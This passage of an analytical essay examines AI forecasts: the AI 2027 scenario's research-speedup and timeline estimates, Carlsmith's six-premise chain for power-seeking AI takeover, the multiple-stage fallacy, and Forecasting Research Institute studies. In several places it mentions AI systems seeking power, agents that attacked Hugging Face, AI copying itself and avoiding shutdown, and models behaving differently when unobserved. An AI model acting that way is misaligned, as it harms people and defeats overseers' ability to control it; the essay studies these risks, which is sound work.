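| Artificial superintelligence, December 2027 | Is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 times | Judgement | |

The middle estimates in the last column add up to 118 years of human research, which the speed-ups shorten to about a year. If AI never sped research up more than five times, the same work would take over 23 years, so the later speed-ups matter far more than the first.

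All of them are estimates rather than measurements. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that writing code becomes about 100 times faster while experiments still take time to run, and ask what a company could do with the extra coding labour. It could concentrate its chips on the most urgent project (1.5 to 3 times faster), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times) and catch bugs before they waste a run (1.2 to 2 times). They also allow for richer experiments and for the blind spots that identical copies share. Multiplying the factors gives 5.8, and they settle on 5, which they call "just a guess".

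Kokotajlo and Lifland tried a similar breakdown for the superhuman researcher, but rejected the resulting 417-fold speedup because it felt too high. They turned to surveys instead. Six AI safety researchers had estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power, and the median answer was 60% of their usual pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, since work at the leading companies needs more computing, and estimated that a thirtieth of the computing would leave 22%. Researchers who think 30 times faster have a thirtieth of the computing for each hour of thought, so they would make progress 30 × 0.22, or about seven, times as fast. A similar extrapolation from the original 60% would have given about 14. Adjusting for extra copies, better researchers and lost diversity raises the speedup from seven to 26.

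A separate survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies led to a total of 24, and Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised by how well the two methods agreed. But both totals include the same factor of 2.5 for replacing a mixed staff with copies of its best member. That factor comes from asking eight friends who work or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the best person there. Any error in their estimate would throw off both totals by the same proportion.

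The times in the last column are just as delicate. To estimate the 19 years, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that ten years of human research lead to an AI as good as a median OpenBrain researcher, and five more to one as good as the best. Total research has then grown by half, from 10 years to 15. By definition the next milestone is twice as far away, so research has to grow by half twice more:

15 × 1.5 × 1.5 − 15 ≈ 19 years

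If the first gap took ten years instead of five, total research would double from 10 to 20, and would have to double twice more:

20 × 2 × 2 − 20 = 60 years

With the same speed-ups, this would lengthen the step from under four months to about eleven months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for the step is 2.3 to 380 years of human research.

The five-year figure implies that returns to research, the *r* of the growth models, are about 4. Tom Davidson's latest estimate at the time was 1.2. Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Davidson mainly measures how much less computing a new algorithm needs to match an old model. Kokotajlo and Lifland also want to count how much more computing an old algorithm would need to match a new model. They think this amount could be enormous, because some old methods might never match the new model. They point out that Magnus Carlsen could study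 chess for billions of years without playing as well as the best programs. They concede that this kind of improvement is harder to measure.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's reply to Amdahl's law also depends on how much better than people AI could become at choosing experiments, which nobody has measured. If AI chose experiments that were three times as valuable, progress could triple even if each experiment took as long to run as before. They think machines could eventually choose at least a thousand times better than the best people, because the best researchers seem much better than the median ones, with no sign of levelling off at the top. That is a reason to expect that machines could improve on the best people, but it doesn't show whether they could be three times better or a thousand times better.

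The last gap includes the step that Mitchell and others doubt, from skill at particular work to skill at everything. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that an AI extremely good at AI research would need only about half of another such jump to be as good in every other field, because many of its skills would transfer. *AI 2027* therefore includes this step, but represents it with a single number based on judgment.

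### The shape of a curve

The story also needs a date for the superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) offers two models. The simpler one extends METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. It starts with 15 minutes at 80% success in March 2025 and doubles the horizon every 4.5 months. Lifland judged that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years on such tasks, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough.

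They then had to choose how the doubling time would change. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would stay the same, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. The table applies each rule to his ten-year target and leaves out the model's other adjustments.

| Each doubling takes | Horizon after one year | Date the horizon reaches ten working years |
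|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 115 minutes | April 2028 |
| The same time | 95 minutes | April 2031 |
| 10% more time than the last | 84 minutes | early 2039 |

In 2025, critics who went through the model's code pointed out that the doubling times under the shrinking rule form a series, 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 and so on, whose total never exceeds 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2028, wherever it starts. If the best model of March 2025 could manage only tasks that take a person one second, the ten-year horizon would arrive 44 months later with a steady doubling time, but only about five months later under the shrinking rule. The forecast therefore depends very little on the data about that model, since making its horizon 900 times shorter barely changes the result.

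Progress could still accelerate. Lifland and Jurkovic argue that, for people, two-month tasks seem only a little harder than one-month tasks, compared with the gap between one-day and two-day tasks. Someone who can manage a project for a month may already have most of the skills to manage one for two months. Lifland and Jurkovic also saw faster growth after 2024, though in only a few models. These are reasons to take acceleration seriously, but neither supports a reduction of exactly 10% per doubling, and the original model included no uncertainty about that figure.

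The second model, which Lifland trusts more, starts from a test of AI research engineering and adds up the time needed to cross seven gaps between the test and real work, such as handling huge codebases and working without automatic feedback. For the gap that covers difficulties nobody has thought of, Lifland estimated 5.5 months and forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated 14.7. Lifland's median estimates for all seven gaps total about 42 months at the 2024 rate of progress, and FutureSearch's total about 75. With this model, Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder was 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2032.

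The forecasters accepted several of the criticisms. In May 2025 Lifland improved the treatment of diminishing returns, made acceleration more likely at long horizons than at short ones, and added uncertainty about how quickly doubling times shrink. His median forecast moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the first model and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the second. Lifland and Jurkovic later withdrew an argument for acceleration and reported a bug. When AI was halfway to a superhuman coder, the code could treat research as about three times as fast, when they had intended just under twice as fast. This made the median about nine months too early.

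The forecasters did not accept that a model should leave out whatever the data can't settle. A disclaimer from December 2025 calls relying on intuition unfortunate but necessary, since "there simply isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively". This is a fair defence of making a forecast. But relying on intuition also means that the simulations mostly work out what the forecasters' judgements imply, and someone with different judgements can run the same code and get a date in a different decade.

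A replacement model appeared in the same month. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), it predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old models did, largely because it predicts that AI will speed up research less before that point.

### How the forecast has fared

When the forecasters graded their predictions for 2025, they estimated that actual progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace. Later figures were about 75% and a range of 70% to 90%. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would arrive after 35 months, in early 2028, and at 75% it would arrive in late 2027. Both dates assume that progress continues at the same fraction of the scenario's pace.

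The writers of AI 2027 did not necessarily think 2027 was the most likely date. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. When the scenario came out, Lifland's own median for the arrival of the superhuman coder, after allowing for factors outside the models, was 2030, and Jurkovic's was 2028. After news articles suggested that the group had moved its forecasts much later, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) showed that their medians had shifted gradually. An update later in 2026 made the group's timelines slightly shorter.

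Some details of the 2026 chapters were good predictions. Agent-1 is poor at video games it hasn't played before, as real models were when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, though this was no longer true of them by September. METR estimates, with some uncertainty, that AI alone made Anthropic's models improve about 1.7 times as fast, which is also within the scenario's range for 2026.

Success so far supports the claim that AI can help with AI research, which many people doubted in early 2025, but it is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. After a year, the three curves for the time horizon had reached 84, 95 and 115 minutes. Tests of this kind can't reliably tell such figures apart, so an observer in March 2026 could have found all three forecasts roughly correct. Yet the curves reach a time horizon of ten years in 2028, 2031 and 2039.

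The later stages also depend on different quantities. No result from 2025 or 2026 could show that a superintelligent researcher would make progress 250 times as fast, or that there is room for a thousandfold improvement in choosing experiments. Models could match the scenario's coding abilities month by month and then stall because they can't learn research taste, or they could fall behind schedule on coding and later progress faster than the scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their uncertainty increases substantially after 2026.

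### A path that ends differently

In the same month as *AI 2027*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a rival account, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge.

Their path has separate stages. Invention produces new methods, such as a better model. Application turns the methods into products that do a particular job. Adoption is usually slow because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades after the technology was available, when owners rearranged whole factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are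 dangerous and a system must first be shown to be safe. Faster invention would therefore not bring equally fast change, and society would have time to adapt.

This account also has steps that need support. An AI company invents the method, builds the application and adopts it itself, without a regulator's approval. Claude came to write most of Anthropic's code in little over a year, so adoption can be quick where the self-improvement loop would run. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that code is only one part of research, and that a company can't learn how well its systems work in hospitals or factories until they are used there. It is an open question how much AI research depends on that kind of knowledge.

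They also assume that AI will generally have to be adopted before it can do serious harm, but most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model that OpenAI had never released.

Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that machines could greatly outperform trained people at tasks such as forecasting political events, because the outcomes depend so much on chance. They may be right about elections, but their view, like Kokotajlo and Lifland's thousandfold figure, is a judgement about how far machines could surpass human ability. People keep control if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but probably can't if Kokotajlo and Lifland are.

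Scott Alexander, one of the *AI 2027* writers, replied in 2025 that people were already adopting AI quickly, often without waiting for their institutions. Members of both groups later published a joint statement in Asterisk. They agreed that AI would probably behave like a normal technology for some time, and that a system able to do everything people can do would not be normal if it arrived soon. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether such a system is close, which depends on the steps that Newport says nobody has explained.

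### What detail buys

A detailed forecast can contain specific mistakes that a vague argument can't, such as a nine-month programming error. Because Lifland and Jurkovic published their estimates, reasoning and code, outsiders could work out which assumption produced an early date, and the forecasters could change that assumption. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* calls *AI 2027* the most extensive explanation so far of how AI could transform the world, and uses it to identify the assumptions readers should watch. AI Futures Project also offers to bet with people who disagree and pays $2,500 for a good alternative scenario.

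José Luis Ricón had already asked for more concrete cases in Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*. He complains that writers often say an advanced AI would defeat humanity but don't describe how. When they do, he says, they tend to rely on self-replicating nanotechnology, recursive self-improvement or the power to persuade anyone of anything. He thinks these may run into physical limits, and that invoking them puts off readers who would otherwise take the danger seriously.

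Ricón solves this by removing all three. His AI is fast, remembers everything and plans better than people, but it manipulates people no better than a skilled con artist and can't improve itself much. He argues that it could still be dangerous in a society where it can rent computers anonymously and impersonate people online, though the same machine could do little in seventeenth-century London. He says an argument should use only the premises it needs. Refuting the intelligence explosion therefore doesn't refute his case. But he assumes that such an AI exists and gives it an openly harmful goal, so he describes the end of the path and skips most of the steps before it.

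*AI 2027* uses many more premises, and some matter more than others. In the scenario, Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, but OpenBrain could still build Agent-3 if they didn't. But the year-long rush to superintelligence wouldn't happen if machines turned out to be only slightly better than people at choosing experiments. The scenario is written like a novel and gives the theft a chapter, while the assumption about experiments is in a supplement that far fewer people read.

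In the AXRP interview, Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are worth working out even when each is unlikely. Readers can easily forget how unlikely a specific story is, because detail can make it feel more likely. In a study published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that US-Soviet relations would then be suspended. The second group gave the higher probability, even though a suspension after an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made the whole story easier to imagine.

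AI Futures Project's role-playing exercise, which it has run more than 30 times, may have a similar effect. It begins in April 2027 with a superhuman coder already built. Researchers and congressional staff who take part can learn a lot about how governments and companies might react, but they do so in a scenario where the disputed first step has already happened.

A story with specific dates can hide how uncertain those dates are. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. In the supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80% range from June 2027 to some time after 2100, even assuming the superhuman coder arrives on schedule.

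## How do forecasters put a probability on an argument with gaps?

Suppose an argument for catastrophe has six steps, and a forecaster gives each of them an 80% chance. The chance that all six happen is

0.8<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.26

or about 26%. If she gives each step 60%, the answer falls to about 5%. She can therefore think every step more likely than not and still think the conclusion very unlikely. A modest disagreement about each step also becomes a large one about the conclusion, since the second answer is less than a fifth of the first.

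Multiplying like this is correct only if each figure is conditional, meaning that it is the chance of a step happening if all the earlier ones already have. Suppose each of two morning trains is late one day in ten, and a flooded track that delays the first usually delays the second too. If the second train is late on 70% of the days when the first is, both are late on 7% of days, not the 1% you would get by multiplying one in ten by one in ten.

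### Six premises and a product

Joseph Carlsmith used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) to estimate the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds research on AI risk.

His argument is about what he calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, persuasion or military strategy. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand the world well enough to see what they could do with power over people.

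| Premise | Chance if the earlier premises hold | Carlsmith's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | His own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't defend in the report |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Planning helps with many tasks, though collections of specialised systems might do as well |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | Developers can't directly control what a trained system aims at, but testing may reveal many problems |
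| 4. Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Some developers will be careless, though earlier incidents may serve as warnings |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | A trillion dollars is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far from losing everything |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | It seems very likely to him, but he has thought about it little |

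The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. He asks readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. When he tried low and high figures for every premise, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Rohin Shah, who chose his own figures before looking at Carlsmith's, reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, and later thought 4% was more accurate.

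This argument doesn't require some of the steps that critics call missing, namely an intelligence explosion or a machine that surpasses people at everything, although rapid self-improvement would make premise 5 more likely. But Newport's complaint still applies to premise 1, where a single probability covers every step between the AI of 2021 and an APS system.

Premises 1 and 2 look much more likely now than in 2021, because AI has improved quickly and companies are eager to sell agents. But even if both were certain, multiplying the other four probabilities would give only about 10%. To reach a much higher estimate, someone has to believe that the systems will be harder to control than Carlsmith originally thought, or that there are other routes to the same disaster.

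### Why long chains can give answers that are too low

Yudkowsky thinks nobody should estimate a probability by multiplying the probabilities of a series of stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates his objection with the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast for Donald Trump. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, for about a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75%.

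Silver may have been right to think the nomination unlikely in advance but, according to Arbital, he misjudged the later stages. A candidate who has survived four stages that were expected to stop him is probably stronger than anyone thought, so forecasters should raise their estimate of his chances at the fifth. People find it hard to imagine being that surprised, so they adjust too little. Silver also listed a stage Trump could skip, because a candidate who wins enough delegates in the fifth stage doesn't have to fight for the nomination at the party convention.

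Either mistake could affect Carlsmith's chain. Premises 4 and 5 both depend on how well companies and governments respond to early warnings. Suppose a good response and a bad one are equally likely, with these results:

| Response to warnings | Chance of premise 4 | Chance of premise 5 if premise 4 holds |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 40% | 10% |
| Bad | 90% | 70% |
| Simple average | 65% | 40% |

The averages match Carlsmith's figures. But if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, the response has probably been bad. The chance of a bad response rises from 50% to about 69%, which raises the chance of premise 5 from 40% to about 52%. A forecaster who used the simple average would get 5.1% for the whole chain when the right answer was 6.6%. (Carlsmith meant his 40% to be conditional already, so this example doesn't show that he made the mistake.)

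The other mistake is to leave out routes to catastrophe. If the incentives in premise 2 are weak, somebody might still build an APS system out of scientific curiosity. Carlsmith's figures imply a 13% chance that such systems are possible but the incentives are weak. If a tenth of those cases ended in catastrophe, the total would rise from 5.1% to 6.4%. Carlsmith describes the product of his probabilities as a lower bound for this reason, and says he would add a percentage point or two.

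In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares is more worried that people who want to look reasonably uncertain habitually choose figures near 50% for each step. An argument with *n* steps then tends towards an answer of one in 2<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them.

To check whether splitting his argument into many steps had lowered his estimate, Carlsmith restated the argument with only three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The result was again about 5%, which suggests that the number of steps wasn't responsible. This is weak evidence, though, because he already knew his first answer and was trying to be consistent. When Soares chose his own figures, he got 77% with three premises and 69% with six, so even his much higher estimate fell when the argument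 was split into more steps.

Soares recommends writing a chain for survival as well. Someone might say that humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the technical problem is fairly easy (75%) and researchers take it seriously and competently (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares doesn't endorse these figures, but they are as moderate as Carlsmith's and lead to nearly the opposite conclusion.

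### Steps that nobody counted

Carlsmith replies that the survival chain is also built on the certainty that people need all three things to survive. If humanity had a 30% chance of surviving when one or more of the three was missing, its overall chance would be about 46%, roughly double the original answer.

An argument for catastrophe can leave out steps in the same way. Someone might say that powerful AI is coming, that some of it will seek power, and that people will then lose control for good. This argument omits Carlsmith's premises 2 and 3, though it sounds complete. Omitting a premise has the same effect as giving it 100%, so the answer triples to 16% with his figures for premises 1, 4, 5 and 6. The missing-steps objection is about this kind of omission, and a critic who makes it should be able to name the missing step and say roughly how probable it is.

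*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that listing alternative routes can also push an estimate too high. Suppose a writer lists ten ways AI could destroy humanity, no two of which can happen together, and gives each 3% because anything smaller feels overconfident. The total is 30%. If each really has a 0.3% chance, the total should be 3%.

So we can't correct an estimate just by adding or removing steps. Carlsmith points out that some predictions do require many separate things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, we should multiply the probabilities. He thinks the steps should match the points on which people have separate doubts. A cause that affects several steps should be a step itself. For example, Silver could have estimated how likely it was that Trump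 was an unusually effective campaigner, and then estimated Trump's chances if he was and if he wasn't.

| Version of Carlsmith's chain | Answer |
|---|---|
| His original six figures | 5.1% |
| With a shared cause behind premises 4 and 5 | 6.6% |
| With one more route added | 6.4% |
| With premises 2 and 3 left out | 16% |
| With Soares's six figures | 69% |

The choice of figures matters even more than the errors. Soares gives 90% to premise 3 and 95% to premise 5, while Carlsmith gives 40% to both. Multiplying the probabilities correctly can't settle their disagreement about how hard it is to control AI and how well people would respond to a disaster.

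### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions, has tested whether discussion can bring such estimates closer together. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that ran from June to October 2022 and included both specialists in fields such as AI and nuclear war and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. The 169 participants answered 172 questions and tried to persuade each other, but they still disagreed widely about the main dangers, including AI.

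*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises a smaller study that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran next, in April and May 2023, and published in 2024. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked for eight weeks with eleven specialists who were worried about AI. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100.

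| Median estimate | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The concerned group's estimates fell slightly, but not all of that drop was due to the discussion. Of the six members who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between the two groups, because each could summarise the other's arguments well.

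The groups also agreed about a step that many critics doubt. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics therefore expected centuries to pass between very capable AI and AI that dominates the world. FRI lists the reason for this expected delay among the questions that need more research.

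They also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disputes reflected different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. It was also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought were of little use for predicting the future.

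The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low human well-being within a thousand years at 40%, and the sceptical group put it at 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) cites this result as a sign that even some sceptics take the danger seriously.

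### Questions that could change a forecast

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions with answers by about 2030 that would change people's estimates for 2100. For each question a participant gives the chance of a yes, her estimate of catastrophe if the answer is yes, and her estimate if it is no. Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a concerned participant who currently says 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance of a yes, which would lower her estimate to 6.2%, while a no would raise it to 29.7%:

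0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

This average has to equal her present estimate. If it came to 15%, she would already expect the evidence to reassure her, so she should lower her estimate now.

One of the best questions the groups found was whether METR or a similar organisation would report that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, FRI expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only around 5%. Questions about AI's economic effects, which get much more public attention, did worse. FRI has published its code and the participants' conditional forecasts in *adversarial-collab*, so others can check its calculations.

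The most useful questions for the concerned group were mostly about alignment research, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. The attack on Hugging Face is closer to the kind of demonstration the sceptics had in mind, although the agents weren't clearly seeking power. FRI could learn a lot by asking the same 22 people how the attack has changed their estimates.

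### How accurate the forecasters have been

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the predictions from 2022. Both groups had expected AI progress to be much slower than it was. The table shows the chance they gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
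|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both easily beat members of the public, but individual forecasters couldn't beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median of the whole group's forecasts was considerably more accurate than one person's forecasts.

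FRI found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of existential risk, and the most accurate forecasters did not agree about the long-term danger.

The errors about benchmarks are good evidence that many forecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress, and they make premise 1 of Carlsmith's chain more likely. They provide little evidence about premises 3 to 5, which depend on what AI systems aim at and how people respond. The sceptics in the 2023 study already expected very capable AI this century, so they could accept all these surprises and keep a low estimate. The early record of *AI 2027* has the same limitation. The speed of progress may still affect the later premises, and Soares would be much more hopeful if general AI arrived after 2070.

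In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, which it planned to survey about once a month. In June 2026 it published results from the spring in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that general AI existed. To qualify, the AI had to outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical job. Assuming such AI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

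The 2050 date is also conditional, so an expert who held both median views would give about a 40% chance of general AI by 2050 (half of the 80%), rather than 50%. FRI has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

### Can such numbers guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change society slowly, argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from data on millions of earlier drivers, and an astronomer can use physics to calculate where an asteroid will go. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no set of similar past cases and no well-tested theory, so they have to rely on their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a number on that judgement makes it look more scientific than it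 is.

They also doubt that a good forecasting record helps with rare events. A common way to score forecasts is to square the difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who says 60% when the true chance is 50% loses 0.01 points per question on average, compared with someone who gives the true chance. Someone who says 1% when the true chance is 0.1% loses only about 0.00008, so a forecaster can exaggerate a rare danger tenfold and still have an excellent score.

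*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also argues that a single probability can mislead, because the uncertainty comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness. In its example, you know that one side of a die has a star and that three others might. The chance of rolling a star is then at least one in six and at most four in six. CSET suggests giving decision-makers both numbers, and calls the lower one belief and the higher one plausibility. A single number between them would hide how much the forecaster didn't know.

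Carlsmith accepts that his probabilities are subjective and unstable, but he thinks a phrase such as "significant risk" is worse because it makes disagreements harder to find. Two officials could both accept the phrase when one means 1% and the other means 40%. He adds that people who care about the future often bet on it through their actions, even if they never write down a forecast.

Both sides have a point, and how much each point matters depends on the policy. Suppose a safety measure is justified if the risk is above 0.1%. In FRI's study, the sceptics' final median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%, so the measure is justified on either estimate and nobody needs to know which is right. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is very strong if a measure is justified only above 5%, because the decision then depends on a figure that careful people put more than a hundred times apart.

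### How afraid people are of being wrong

Fisher and Severini (2025) offer another explanation for why discussion changes so little. In *Making AI Inevitable*, they study the debate over whether general AI will transform society, for better or worse, and conclude that the dispute is mostly about history and philosophy and much less about the technology. They divide each side into a strong and a weak camp by how much risk of error its members will accept.

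| | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Expect transformation | It is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible (Bostrom) | It is inevitable (Kurzweil) |
| Doubt it | Long-range forecasts are possible, but growth will level off (Theodore Modis, who studies growth curves) | Nobody can usefully forecast that far ahead (the philosopher Margaret Boden) |

A strong sceptic avoids error by refusing to make long-range claims. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years. People in the two weak camps accept the risk of error and make forecasts, so they can argue with each other about which curve fits the data. Neither camp can make much progress with someone who rejects long-range forecasting. This resembles the division in FRI's study, where one group was willing to reason through several uncertain steps and the other wanted to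 see real demonstrations.

Each side favours a kind of curve that has produced at least one wrong forecast. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal production and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Modis fitted a levelling curve to internet use and expected it to stop at around 72%, but it has reached about 92% in the United States.

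Fisher and Severini think the side that expects transformation has more to prove, because it has to show that machines can be intelligent, that the long-run pattern of history will continue, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. This is also a chain of steps, and the last one seems too strict. If general AI is a finite distance away, steady progress would also reach it, but later. Fisher and Severini are right, however, that those who call the outcome inevitable have to be certain of every step.

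They also warn that who answers an expert survey may bias its results. In the surveys Bostrom used for his 2014 book, about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had organised. FRI found its concerned participants through Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and through people in the effective altruism movement. Carlsmith says that most of the people he discusses these issues with are worried about them, and that he can't fully correct for this.

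### Checking a chain

Anyone who meets an argument of this kind can check it in four stages.

1. **List the steps.** Suppose every listed step is true, and ask whether the conclusion could still be false. If it could, a step is missing, and the argument is treating it as certain.
2. **Make each figure conditional.** Imagine that the earlier steps have really happened and ask what sort of world that would be. If one cause affects several steps, do the calculation separately for each possibility and then average the answers.
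3. **Add other routes.** For each step, ask how the conclusion could come about without it, and take care not to count the same case twice. Then write a chain for the opposite conclusion. The two answers should add up to 100%. If someone's chain for catastrophe gives 5% and her chain for survival gives 22.5%, at least one of them leaves something out.
4. **Say what would change each figure, and by how much.** A forecaster might give Carlsmith's premise 3 a 40% chance and plan to lower it to 20% if training against power-seeking also worked on models that thought nobody was watching. If she considers success and failure equally likely, a failure has to raise her figure to 60%. With Carlsmith's other figures unchanged, the experiment would move the total from 5.1% to either 2.6% or 7.7%.
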